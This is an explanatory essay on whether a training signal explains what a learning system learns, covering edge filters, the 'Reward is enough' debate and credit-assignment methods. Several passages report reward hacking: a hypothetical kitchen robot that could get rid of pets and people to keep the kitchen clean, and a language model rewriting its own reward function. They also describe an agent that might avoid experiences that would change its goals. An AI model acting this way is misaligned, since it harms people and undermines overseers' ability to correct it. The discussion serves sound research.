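# How far a training signal explains the knowledge a learning system acquires

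## What a training signal is and what it is asked to explain

A training signal tells a learning system, during training, how well it did or what it should have done. For a program that plays a board game, the signal may be only a win or a loss at the end of each game. For a program that sorts photographs, it is usually a label that a person gave each picture. Systems trained on such limited signals often develop abilities and internal machinery that the signals don't specify, and researchers disagree about how much of this the signals explain. Under the "reward is enough" hypothesis, maximising reward in a rich enough environment would suffice to produce the abilities that go with intelligence. Other researchers give more weight to the training examples, or to what engineers built in before training.

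An image classifier trained to tell whether a photograph contains a cat is a good test case. Its only guidance during training is the right answer for each photograph, "cat" or "no cat". Nobody tells it that cats have outlines, or that an outline is mostly a place where light meets dark. Yet the first stage of the trained program typically contains edge detectors, which are units that respond strongly to a boundary between light and dark at a certain place and orientation. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that first-layer filters often converge on edge and blob detectors whatever task the network learned.

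If the same filters turn up under every task, the task may have little to do with them. It is also possible that edges are useful for nearly every visual task, so very different signals all lead to edge filters. The observation alone is consistent with both explanations.

### Inside the classifier

A neural network is a large collection of simple units in layers. Each unit collects numbers from units in the layer below, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the total input to a unit with three inputs as

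x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

where f(z₁) is the output of the first unit below, w₁ is the weight on the connection from it, and so on. The unit's own output is f(x). Training changes the weights, so whatever the network acquires in training has to sit there.

The first layer reads the pixels. In a convolutional network, the kind behind most of the results on edge detectors, each unit in that layer covers one small patch of the image, and units at different places share the same weights. A filter is such a pattern of weights, through which a unit reads its patch. To see how a handful of weights can detect an edge, take the Sobel kernel, a filter that engineers designed by hand and that the textbook holds up beside the learned ones. In one orientation its nine weights, for a patch of three pixels by three, are:

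```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

If a dark pixel counts as 0 and a light one as 1, the products for a patch with a light right-hand column and two dark columns add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For a patch that is light all over, the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. The sum is also 0 when the bottom row is light and the other two are dark (−1 + 0 + 1). These nine weights therefore detect a vertical boundary but not a horizontal one.

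Before training, a network's weights are usually random and the output of its first layer is nonsense. To get from there to something like Sobel's numbers, training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer fell from the right one. Suppose the network gives a probability *p* that the photograph shows a cat, and the label is "cat". A common loss is −log *p*, which comes to about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The gradient is then a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its entry:

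new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the step size. Computing those entries is one way to do credit assignment, which means working out how much each weight contributed to an outcome and so how it should change.

A feature is a property of the input that some part of the system responds to and that later parts use. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Both definitions require use. If a first-layer unit responds perfectly to upright edges but its outgoing weights are all zero, it carries information about edges that no later part uses, so it represents nothing for this network.

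### From a win to a full target output

Training signals differ in how much guidance they give. The coarsest give only the final result. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a machine made of matchboxes that learned tic-tac-toe from such a signal. It had one box for each position, holding beads of a different colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and played the corresponding move. After the game, he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result, so sound moves in a lost game were penalised along with the blunder that lost it.

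The difficulty is general. Barto (1995) points out that feedback that only evaluates generally covers the consequences of everything the system has done so far. Language models trained by reinforcement learning can face the difficulty on a much larger scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the reasoning chains of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, can be up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The only feedback on such a chain may be a single verdict on its final answer.

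A class label is a little finer than a win or loss. It comes once per picture and gives the right answer, whereas a win or loss only scores the answer given. How much this adds depends on the number of classes. With a thousand classes, a verdict of "wrong" leaves 999 candidates, while a label leaves one. If the only classes are "cat" and "not cat", the verdict is as informative as the label because only one other answer is possible. The cat classifier's signal is therefore close to the coarse end of the range, and it makes sense to group wins, verdicts of right or wrong, and class labels together as outcome signals, meaning coarse signals that score only the result.

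A language model in its first phase of training predicts each word of a text from the words before it. The text then supplies the correct word, so there is a new target at every position, with tens of thousands of possible answers. The most detailed signal is a full target output, such as every pixel of a clean image when the input was a noisy copy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has long ranked learning methods in a similar way. Synced (2019) reported his view that how large a machine one can train depends on how much information it has to predict, and that human labels and reward require it to predict very little.

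The ordering is rough because signals differ in how often they arrive as well as in how much each one rules out. Even the most detailed signal is limited, because training specifies the output a network should produce but leaves open how the network produces it, as Song, Yang and Wang (2016) note in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*. A clean target image, for example, contains edges but no instruction to build a unit that detects them.

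### What else goes into training

Besides the signal, four things enter the training of the cat classifier:

- the data, which here means the photographs themselves, without their labels
- the architecture, which fixes how many units there are, how they spread over the layers and connect, and which function each one applies
- the starting weights
- the learning rule, which turns the signal and the network's own activity into changes of the weights

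The vocabulary is fairly standard. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, describes a learning algorithm that updates a network's initial weights step by step to reduce the loss on the training data, and treats the architecture as a separate choice.

The loss function belongs with the signal, because it only converts "should have said cat" into a number. The gradient is not part of the signal, because it depends on all five ingredients. The same photograph, label and loss produce a different gradient if the starting weights are different. Anyone who says "the signal" shaped the filters, but means the gradient, is therefore also crediting the other four ingredients. In next-word prediction, the signal is harder to separate from the input because both come from the same text, whereas an experimenter can shuffle the cat labels without changing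 the photographs.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the observation that an engineer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained, for example, had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Practitioners understand the code and teach it to students, but nobody can read the weights in that way or state in a few sentences how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

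Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of what a network's weights encode comes from the world, which is full of peculiarities that no short rule captures. An adult knows, they note, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red, and none of this follows from anything more general. Some tasks can be reduced to short rules. Three are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for Go. As evidence that recognising objects is more like Go, they cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 free parameters.

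The argument is persuasive about how much a finished network holds. It is less helpful on where each part came from, because the compression figure measures only the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording also count labels as data. They group pictures and labels together as "data sources", separate from the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimisation method. Most of the content could therefore come from the data in this sense whether the labels supplied a great deal of it or almost none.

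Neuroscientists who borrow from deep learning often list three components that a designer specifies: the objective function (the quantity that training improves, such as a loss), the learning rule and the architecture. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, adds a fourth, the training data. Neither list includes the starting weights, but the training signal is one of several components on both, as is the loss function in Lillicrap and Kording's division.

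Being on the list does not show that an ingredient affects any particular feature. Edge filters might come out the same under ten architectures and fail to appear under an eleventh. Testing for an effect requires varying one ingredient while holding the others fixed.

### What counts as knowledge

For the classifier, a working definition of knowledge is information held in the weights that the system uses to perform well. The edge filters meet this definition, but the unit with no outgoing weights does not because it cannot affect the output.

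Some philosophers require more than the working definition does. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five definitions from the philosophical literature to language models. The closest to the working definition is a pragmatic one drawn from J. L. Austin, on which a system knows something if it believes it and the belief helps it make correct predictions. Other definitions require a justification, or require that the belief arose from an aim at truth. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 60% disagreed with the pragmatic definition and 62% agreed with the one about aiming at truth. The questionnaire used the word "useful" for the pragmatic definition, which Fierro and colleagues concede may have misled people. Asked whether language models currently know anything,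 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%.

Whether a system knows a particular fact can depend on how knowledge is defined. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3, a language model from Meta, about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge requires a belief to be consistent with the system's other beliefs, Llama-3 does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the pragmatic definition it does, since "mammals do not lay eggs" nearly always leads to correct predictions.

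All five definitions concern propositions, which can be true or false. An edge filter is not a proposition and is nearer to what Gilbert Ryle called knowing how. The dispute therefore matters less for edge detectors than for a language model's grasp of capitals and dates.

### Three questions about one filter

To ask whether the signal explains the edge filters is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

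The classifier started with random weights, and the training signal is part of the reason it now has any such feature at all. Without a loss there is no gradient, and gradient descent would have left the weights unchanged. But this explains little, because a meaningless signal would also have changed the weights.

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found that deep networks perform about as well when their first layer stays frozen at random filters. Edge filters therefore don't seem necessary for doing well on the task. Something other than the need for a low loss has to explain why training produces edge filters rather than others that would work as well.

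We can also ask why a feature has the content it does. Its content is what it represents, as distinct from whatever merely causes or accompanies it. An edge detector responds to a jump in brightness. In photographs such jumps often mark the outlines of objects, but shadows and the stripes on a cushion produce them too. The label "cat" does not specify whether the detector represents the jump or the outline. The problem gets harder in the later layers. If every cat in the training photographs sat on a sofa, a unit that helped the network to answer "cat" might represent cats or sofas, and the signal would have favored it equally in either case. Engineers could trace every step by which gradient descent built that unit and still disagree about which of the two it represents.

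## The argument that an outcome signal is enough

The best-known case for the power of a simple signal is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving a single goal, maximising reward. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a number that measures how well it is doing.

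Their set-up has two parts. The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else, including the agent's own body. At each time *t* the agent receives an observation O and picks an action A on the basis of its whole history H:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

The environment also supplies a reward at each step. The agent's objective is some total of these rewards, such as their sum over a fixed period. Reward can therefore be richer than an outcome signal, and Silver and colleagues hold that an agent can't learn over very long streams of experience without feedback along the way. However, their main example, DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero, had only an outcome signal. It learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

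### One reward, many abilities

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is a full stomach. To earn it, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff other squirrels about the hiding places so that they don't steal the nuts. The reward isn't defined in terms of memory, but a squirrel without memory would go hungry. Silver and colleagues think a single reward explains more than a separate goal for each ability would. A goal such as "tell crocodiles from logs" describes what an ability does, whereas the reward also explains why an animal has that ability.

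Silver and colleagues expect similar abilities to arise under very different rewards, as long as the environment is complex. This is a much stronger claim than that a behaviour can be induced by designing a reward for it, such as a point for every correctly identified object. One of their examples is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a company.

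"Reward is enough" defines knowledge as information internal to the agent, for instance in its parameters, and doesn't claim that an agent learns all of it. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Animals get this kind of knowledge from evolution, and machines get it from their designers. But a rich world contains far more to know than an agent can hold, so most knowledge has to depend on what the individual encounters. An early human born in the Arctic needed to know about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa needed to know about savannah and lions.

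The argument extends to perception. Engineers usually train it on labelled examples and count every error equally. But an animal that mistakes a crocodile for something else is in more or less danger depending on whether it is walking or swimming, and reward reflects that difference. Reward also covers kinds of perception that involve acting, such as feeling for an object in a pocket, and many uses of perception for which nobody has labels.

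The argument relies largely on two assumptions. The first is that the environment is rich enough to require the abilities; a squirrel that eats from a bowl could do without memory. The second is that the learner is powerful. Silver and colleagues describe a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Their hypothesis leaves open how the agent works, but they separately conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will acquire the abilities in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this takes. They write that the speed and extent of learning depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the inductive biases, which are the learner's built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others. They also concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

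Proponents of this argument answer the objection that a single number is too little to learn from by saying that an agent can use further signals from its experience. It can learn to predict its future reward from features of what it observes, learn to predict the observations themselves, or learn by watching other agents.

### From reward to experience

Silver and Sutton have since shifted the emphasis to experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect a new generation of agents to become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience" rather than human data. An agent's experience includes everything it observes, and reward is a small part of that. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, their plan centers on world models, which are simulations that let an agent predict the consequences of its actions. Their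 example of the new approach is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* quotes their description of it as learning through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". That proving system, which people built, is part of AlphaProof's environment.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder reports that he wants the company to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. By September the company was valued at $5 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable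 Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, says it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the founders' "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. If that is right, much of what an agent knows at any moment comes from the part of the world it has just encountered.

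### What "enough" can mean

The claim that reward is enough can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, the reward signal suffices given a rich environment and a capable learner. On the strong reading, the signal alone explains what the system ends up knowing. A spark is enough to blow up a room full of gas only in the weak sense, because the energy of the explosion comes from the gas. The title of *Reward is enough* suggests the strong reading, but Silver and colleagues defend the weak one, since they allow for innate knowledge and say that results depend on the learner's inductive biases.

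The pebble example even counts against the strong reading. If an agent would develop much the same vision whether its reward came from pebbles, food or the avoidance of pain, then the choice of reward makes little difference to its vision. The three cases share the environment and the learner. Edge filters raise the same problem on a small scale, because they appear whatever task a network learned.

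The weak reading can become too easy to satisfy. If a "capable learner" is defined as one that acquires whatever would raise its reward, no counterexample is possible. To be informative, the weak reading needs a description of the environment and the learner that doesn't already include the knowledge in question.

### The strong reading as five premises

Silver and colleagues don't argue for the strong reading step by step. The following is a reconstruction of what someone who held it would need to believe:

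1. The signal can reach every weight.
2. Training builds useful features because they are useful.
3. Enough information comes in to determine those features.
4. The score favours the internal organisation that the system ends up with over its rivals.
5. What each part of the system represents follows from what the signal rewarded.

From these premises, the argument concludes that the signal explains the system's knowledge.

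For the cat classifier, this means that an error in the answer "cat" affects the first-layer filters, and that edge filters appear because they help the network to answer. The training process has to supply enough information to pick them out. A label scores only the answer, so two networks that give the same answers get the same score, and edge filters must therefore lead to better answers than other possible filters would. The labels also have to determine whether a later unit represents cats or the sofas they sit on.

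Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that the signal *alone* explains the knowledge. The premise that enough information comes in is plausible if it includes what the squirrel sees, such as the position of a nut, but then it supports only the weak reading. To support the strong reading, all the information would have to come from the reward, which is much harder to believe because the reward is a single number.

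Most of the other premises have a similar gap. Whether an error can affect a given weight depends on how the architecture connects that weight to the output. Which alternative solutions the score has to rule out depends on what the architecture can compute and where the starting weights begin the search. The strong conclusion follows only if each premise holds because of the signal and still holds after reasonable changes to the rest of the setup, such as the architecture and starting weights.

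One premise could be true even if another is false. For example, a label could explain why a network has a unit that responds to cats, while the photographs explain most of its edge filters.

### The charge of circularity

Herbert Roitblat criticised the hypothesis in *Building artificial intelligence*, published by TechTalks soon after the hypothesis appeared. He reduces it to three propositions: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and success in achieving goals is measured by reward. He says that together they explain intelligence in terms of itself, and compares this with Molière's candidate doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

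He is right about "intelligence" in general. If the word means success at getting reward, it is uninformative to say that maximising reward produces intelligence. But memory and perception have definitions that don't mention reward, so the claim that a squirrel needs them to stay fed could be false.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) gives a case in which such a claim does seem false. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness. They write that to maximise this reward, the robot must have language, so that it can predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence, so that it can encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that the robot could also destroy the utensils and get rid of the pets, the children and their parents, which would keep the kitchen clean permanently without requiring social intelligence.

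Silver and colleagues could reply that, as they say in a footnote, a person judges the cleanliness by occasional inspection, and that no reasonable inspector would approve of that kitchen. Glukhov anticipates this sort of reply. He grants that one can put the missing constraints into the reward or the environment, but argues that an intelligent person then has to supply them. Even if the inspector's verdict is a single number, it depends on what the inspector knows about kitchens and children.

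Roitblat's other worry about explanation applies to the premise that training builds features because they are useful. He borrows it from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised biologists for assuming that every trait must be an adaptation. Their example is the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular surfaces where two arches meet. The spandrels are richly decorated, but they exist because the architect chose arches, and he didn't design the building around them.

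A network may use a feature that arose for some other reason, so later layers' reliance on edge filters doesn't show that training built the filters for that purpose. A better test is to remove or replace the feature and measure what the network loses. When Chowers and Weiss froze random filters in the first layer, the network lost little.

### What the signal has to work on

Roitblat also compares reward to natural selection, which can only choose among variants that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. In his view, reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions the learner can already perform, and at least for now the designers supply those actions.

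In two cases, learning owed more to the set-up than the investigators noticed. Behaviourists trained pigeons to peck a lit key for grain, and researchers discovered only many years later that pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box without any reward. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense, apparently from examples alone. Two years later Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that the network's code for the sounds of words already contained the information it needed to succeed.

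Roitblat seems right about actions. A Go program whose only outputs are legal moves will never do anything else, whatever the reward. Features are different because gradient descent changes weights a little at a time rather than choosing among finished candidates, and it can build features that nothing in the starting network resembled.

A network with two weights is enough to see how. The first weight multiplies an input of 1 and the second multiplies the result, so the output is w₁w₂. Let the target be 1 and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The gradient's entry for w₁ is then

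∂L/∂w₁ = −2w₂(1 − w₁w₂)

and the entry for w₂ is the same with the two weights swapped. If both weights start at 0.1, each entry is −0.198. Both weights therefore grow, and with small steps they keep growing until their product is close to 1. If both start at exactly 0, both entries are 0 and nothing ever changes, although the loss there is 1 and a perfect solution, with a loss of 0, exists at 1 and 1. So the signal didn't need a finished candidate, but it did need starting weights that gave it some slope to follow.

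A reader's comment under Roitblat's article makes the best reply on behalf of the hypothesis. The reader writes that nobody in this debate, including Skinner and the DeepMind group, thinks the brain starts as a blank slate. Their point, according to the reader, is that survival and reproduction, which are also rewards, shaped the inherited machinery. This supports the weak reading, but it changes which signal explains the knowledge. Reproductive success over millions of years may explain why a squirrel is born able to learn about nuts, but the feeling of a full stomach doesn't. In an artificial network, engineers supply most of the starting machinery. The same reader thinks Silver and colleagues overlook how much animals learn without reward, from living in an environment whose parts predict one another.

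### Behaviourism with an inside

Roitblat and Glukhov are both reminded of B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who tried to explain behaviour, including speech, by its history of reinforcement. In Roitblat's retelling, Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are too easy to give. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", the behaviourist infers that the person was once rewarded for saying "Dutch" in response to some feature of the painting. Had the person said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", the explanation would have had the same form, and in no case could Skinner identify the feature or the earlier reward.

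Silver and colleagues distinguish their view from behaviourism on the grounds that a reinforcement learner may build and use an internal state. Glukhov denies that this is a difference. He points out that even Skinner's radical behaviourism accepted internal states, but treated them as by-products of an organism's genes and its history with the environment. He also maps the psychologist's stimuli and responses to states and actions in reinforcement learning, and reinforcement and punishment to reward.

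Glukhov seems to be right about the history. But practical differences between organisms and artificial networks weaken Chomsky's objection. Skinner set aside what happens inside the organism partly because most of it was inaccessible. Engineers can record every reward a network received, read its weights at every step and switch units off to see the effect. If someone claims that reward produced a particular unit, others can check. That removes the excuse for inventing a reward after the fact, but anyone who attributes a feature to the signal still has to do the checking.

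### One brain, several signals

The argument so far depends on one signal training the whole system. Steve Byrnes, who compares the brain with reinforcement learners, thinks brains don't work this way. A young songbird, for example, has to learn its song, so its reward should be higher the better it sings. But the bird also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and it needs the most practice when it sings badly, so practice should be most rewarding then. These requirements conflict unless the circuit that controls the song and the circuit that controls how the bird spends its time get different signals. Byrnes finds this arrangement in the neuroscience of real birds.

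Byrnes's more serious case concerns perception. A camper wakes to see a huge spider running at him, and a learning rule then adjusts his whole brain to make such unpleasant moments rarer. Some of the changes make him more careful about where he sleeps. Others could make him worse at seeing spiders, since a spider he doesn't notice doesn't frighten him. A system that trains its perception on the same reward as its actions risks wishful thinking, so Byrnes expects perception to learn from other signals, above all from whether its predictions come true.

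Some of the brain's circuits may not be learned. In the discussion under Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Byrnes gives the example of the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He believes the genome specifies it in detail, because an animal that had to learn to regulate its heart rate would die before it succeeded.

One can defend a single reward by making the agent's objective its total reward over a lifetime. Practice leads to better songs later, and a camper who can't see spiders will eventually get bitten, so both conflicts disappear in principle. But the learner would have to connect a bite next month with a change in its vision today, which is a very hard credit assignment problem. A signal that arrives with every failed prediction is much easier to learn from.

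Silver and colleagues can accept all this, since they allow an agent to use additional signals in pursuit of reward. Byrnes expects that answer and doesn't object to calling the whole system a more sophisticated reinforcement learner, though he doubts that readers take this from the paper. The label matters little to the question of where knowledge comes from. When the next observation corrects a prediction, it shows the system what it should have predicted. The observation is therefore a training signal too, and what an agent learns from it doesn't come from the reward alone.

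### Does a lower loss explain what a system learns?

Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement-learning theory, questions the link between what a signal rewards and what a system comes to pursue. He describes reward as changing an agent's computations step by step. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. This may strengthen a routine such as "if the trash recogniser fires near the centre of view, grab". On Turner's account, the robot need not represent or pursue the reward itself. He limits the claim to policy gradients, a family of methods that use reward to raise or lower the probability of actions.

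Turner thinks it is invalid to infer, as many people do, that an agent trained for high reward will care about reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that care about that above all. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

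Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), objected in the comments under the essay. He wrote that when we ask whether gradient descent will learn model A or model B, a lower loss for A is a "strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" of why it would learn A. He granted that this is not a theorem and that gradient descent can miss the best solution. Turner replied that he uses "mechanistic" to mean describing the causal chain by which something happens, and that a lower loss only gives a reason to expect the result.

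The two-weight network suggests that Christiano and Turner are each right about something. A product of 1 has a lower loss than a product of 0, and gradient descent with small steps reaches it from nearly every starting point. A start at exactly 0 and 0 is one of the rare exceptions. Someone who compared only the losses would predict the product correctly, so Christiano's kind of explanation is useful here. But both weights end near 1 if they start at 0.1, and near −1 if they start at −0.1, with the same loss in both cases. Explaining which pair the network ends up with requires following the steps from the start, as Turner recommends. For larger networks, comparing losses is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown in general that training can get from one candidate to the other.

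The commenters also disagreed about how closely reward has to match the task. Byrnes suggested that an agent whose early rewards nearly all came with finished tasks might come to want finished tasks, reward, or both, and that an agent that already cared about the task might avoid experiences that would change its mind. Christiano thought that an agent would come to want the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, a very strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that human feedback always contains small mismatches, so an agent that reasons about what will earn the highest rating can almost always do slightly better. Byrnes agreed that this matters if other things are equal, but they may not be. For example, training methods often penalise some solutions for reasons unrelated to reward.

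In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner still holds that high reward in training doesn't by definition produce an agent that pursues reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its language model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he has changed his mind about another argument. In 2022 he argued that an agent was unlikely to come to seek reward because it knows nothing about reward early in training, so training has no thought of reward to strengthen. A language model has read about reward long before its reinforcement learning begins, and he now thinks training could strengthen what is already there. The same reward could therefore have different effects on a network with random weights and on one that has already learned from text.

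## How one number comes to change millions of weights

A training signal can explain what a network knows only if it changes the network's weights. A win or a loss is a single number, and some procedure has to turn it into a separate change for each of perhaps millions of weights, raising some and lowering others. Most practical and theoretical work uses one of three methods. They differ in how much information about the network they need, which largely determines how fast they learn.

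### Trying random changes

The simplest method, weight perturbation, treats the network as a sealed box. Run the network and note the loss. Then add a small random number to every weight, run the network again on the same input and compare. If the loss fell, move the weights in the direction of the random change, and if it rose, move them the other way. The rule for each weight is

Δw = −(η/σ²)(L′ − L)ψ

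Here L is the original loss, L′ is the loss with the disturbed weights, ψ is the random number added to this weight, σ² is the variance of those random numbers, and η is the step size. The difference L′ − L is the same for every weight.

A weight will often get credit for an improvement that other weights caused, so it may seem odd that this works at all. It works because the mistakes average out. For small disturbances, the loss changes by about

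L′ − L ≈ g₁ψ₁ + g₂ψ₂ + … + gₙψₙ

where g₁ is the gradient's entry for the first weight, and so on. To get the first weight's update, the rule multiplies this sum by ψ₁. Over many trials, products such as ψ₁ψ₂ are positive as often as negative and average to zero, while ψ₁² averages to σ². Only g₁σ² remains, and after division by σ² the average update is −ηg₁, exactly the step that gradient descent would take.

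On a single trial, though, the other terms remain and add noise to the first weight's update, and a larger network has more of them. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated the effect of this noise for one layer of linear units with N inputs and M outputs, which has MN weights. The noise in an update is typically √(MN) times as large as the useful part, so averaging it away takes about MN trials.

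Node perturbation reduces the noise by disturbing each unit's total input instead of its individual weights. A unit with a hundred inputs then needs one random number per trial rather than a hundred. If a higher total helps, each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. This step relies on the fact that a unit adds up its weighted inputs. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, describe this step as a small piece of backpropagation inside the method.

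Werfel and colleagues found that, when each method uses its best step size, exact gradient descent learns faster than node perturbation by a factor of M, the number of outputs, and node perturbation learns faster than weight perturbation by a factor of N, the number of inputs. In their simulation with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, these factors make node perturbation about 25 times slower than gradient descent and weight perturbation about 500 times slower.

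These factors describe something close to a worst case. With a small enough step size, all three methods learn at the same rate because the noise averages out over many tiny steps, but then all three are slow. The ranking of the two perturbation methods can also change on tasks that extend over time and give a single score at the end, which Züge and colleagues studied. Node perturbation needs fresh noise at every moment of such a task, whereas weight perturbation can keep one disturbance throughout, and it often did as well or better. Convolutional networks are another exception, because their layers may have more unit activities than weights (*Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, 2025). For example, a filter with nine weights that reads a hundred places in an image produces a hundred totals to disturb.

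*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares the cruder method, weight perturbation, with backpropagation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and nearly 80,000 weights, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy after ten passes through the training images, against 97.4% for backpropagation. It reached about 97% after some 30,000 passes at a batch size of 4,000 images. With five hidden layers, it reached only 73.1% in ten passes, and the deeper networks never matched backpropagation with the amounts of training tried.

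One number can train every weight in a modest network without any information about how the network is built. The premise holds in that sense, but training this way is very inefficient and becomes more so as the network grows.

### Rewarding the action taken

The policy gradient gets its randomness from the learner's own choices. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic version under the name REINFORCE. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, picks one at random according to those probabilities and receives a reward *r*. Each weight then changes by

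Δw = η(r − b) · ∂log π(a)/∂w

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The derivative gives the direction in which the weight would have to move to make that action more likely. A reward above the baseline moves the weight that way, and a reward below it moves the weight back.

The logarithm corrects for how often the network takes each action. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. If the network takes one action nine times in ten and another once in ten, the common action gets nine times as many updates, but dividing by its probability makes each one proportionally smaller. Williams proved that the average update therefore follows the gradient of the expected reward. The baseline can make individual updates less noisy, but it doesn't affect this average, because the probabilities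 of all the actions always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0.

If a single reward arrives after many steps, Williams's rule adds up the derivatives from all the steps and multiplies the total by that reward. If a language model wrote a long chain of reasoning and received one reward at the end, this basic rule would multiply the derivatives for every token, including those where the model made mistakes, by that same reward.

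Hidden units raise a further difficulty because they don't choose the action. One solution is to make them random as well, treat each unit's output as its own action, and send every unit the same reward. Updating a unit again requires no information about the rest of the network. Chung (2020), in *Every Hidden Unit Maximizing Output Weights Maximizes The Global Reward*, explains that such updates are right on average but too noisy for all but the smallest networks. When dozens of units act at random, the reward depends only slightly on what any one of them did.

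Chung tested the method on a network of 97 units and 4,545 weights. The input had 37 binary digits. The first five specified one of the other 32, and the network had to report that digit's value. When every unit received the same reward, learning was very slow even over 40 million samples. It was much faster when each hidden unit's reward was the change in the size of its outgoing weights. The idea is that later units develop large weights on a unit that is useful to them, so these weights contain information about that unit's own contribution that the shared reward lacks.

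The usual solution is to combine methods. Chung describes a network that applies REINFORCE only at its output and trains the hidden units by backpropagation. Backpropagation then does most of the credit assignment, although the training signal is still a single reward.

### Working backwards from the loss

Backpropagation calculates the derivatives instead of estimating them from trials. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes two passes. The forward pass computes every unit's output from the bottom layer to the top. The backward pass starts from the difference between the output and the target, then works down through the layers.

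For each unit, let *s* be its total input and δ the derivative ∂L/∂s, which measures how steeply the loss would rise if that total grew a little. Once the δ values of the units above are available, the value for a unit below them is

δ = f′(s) · (v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …)

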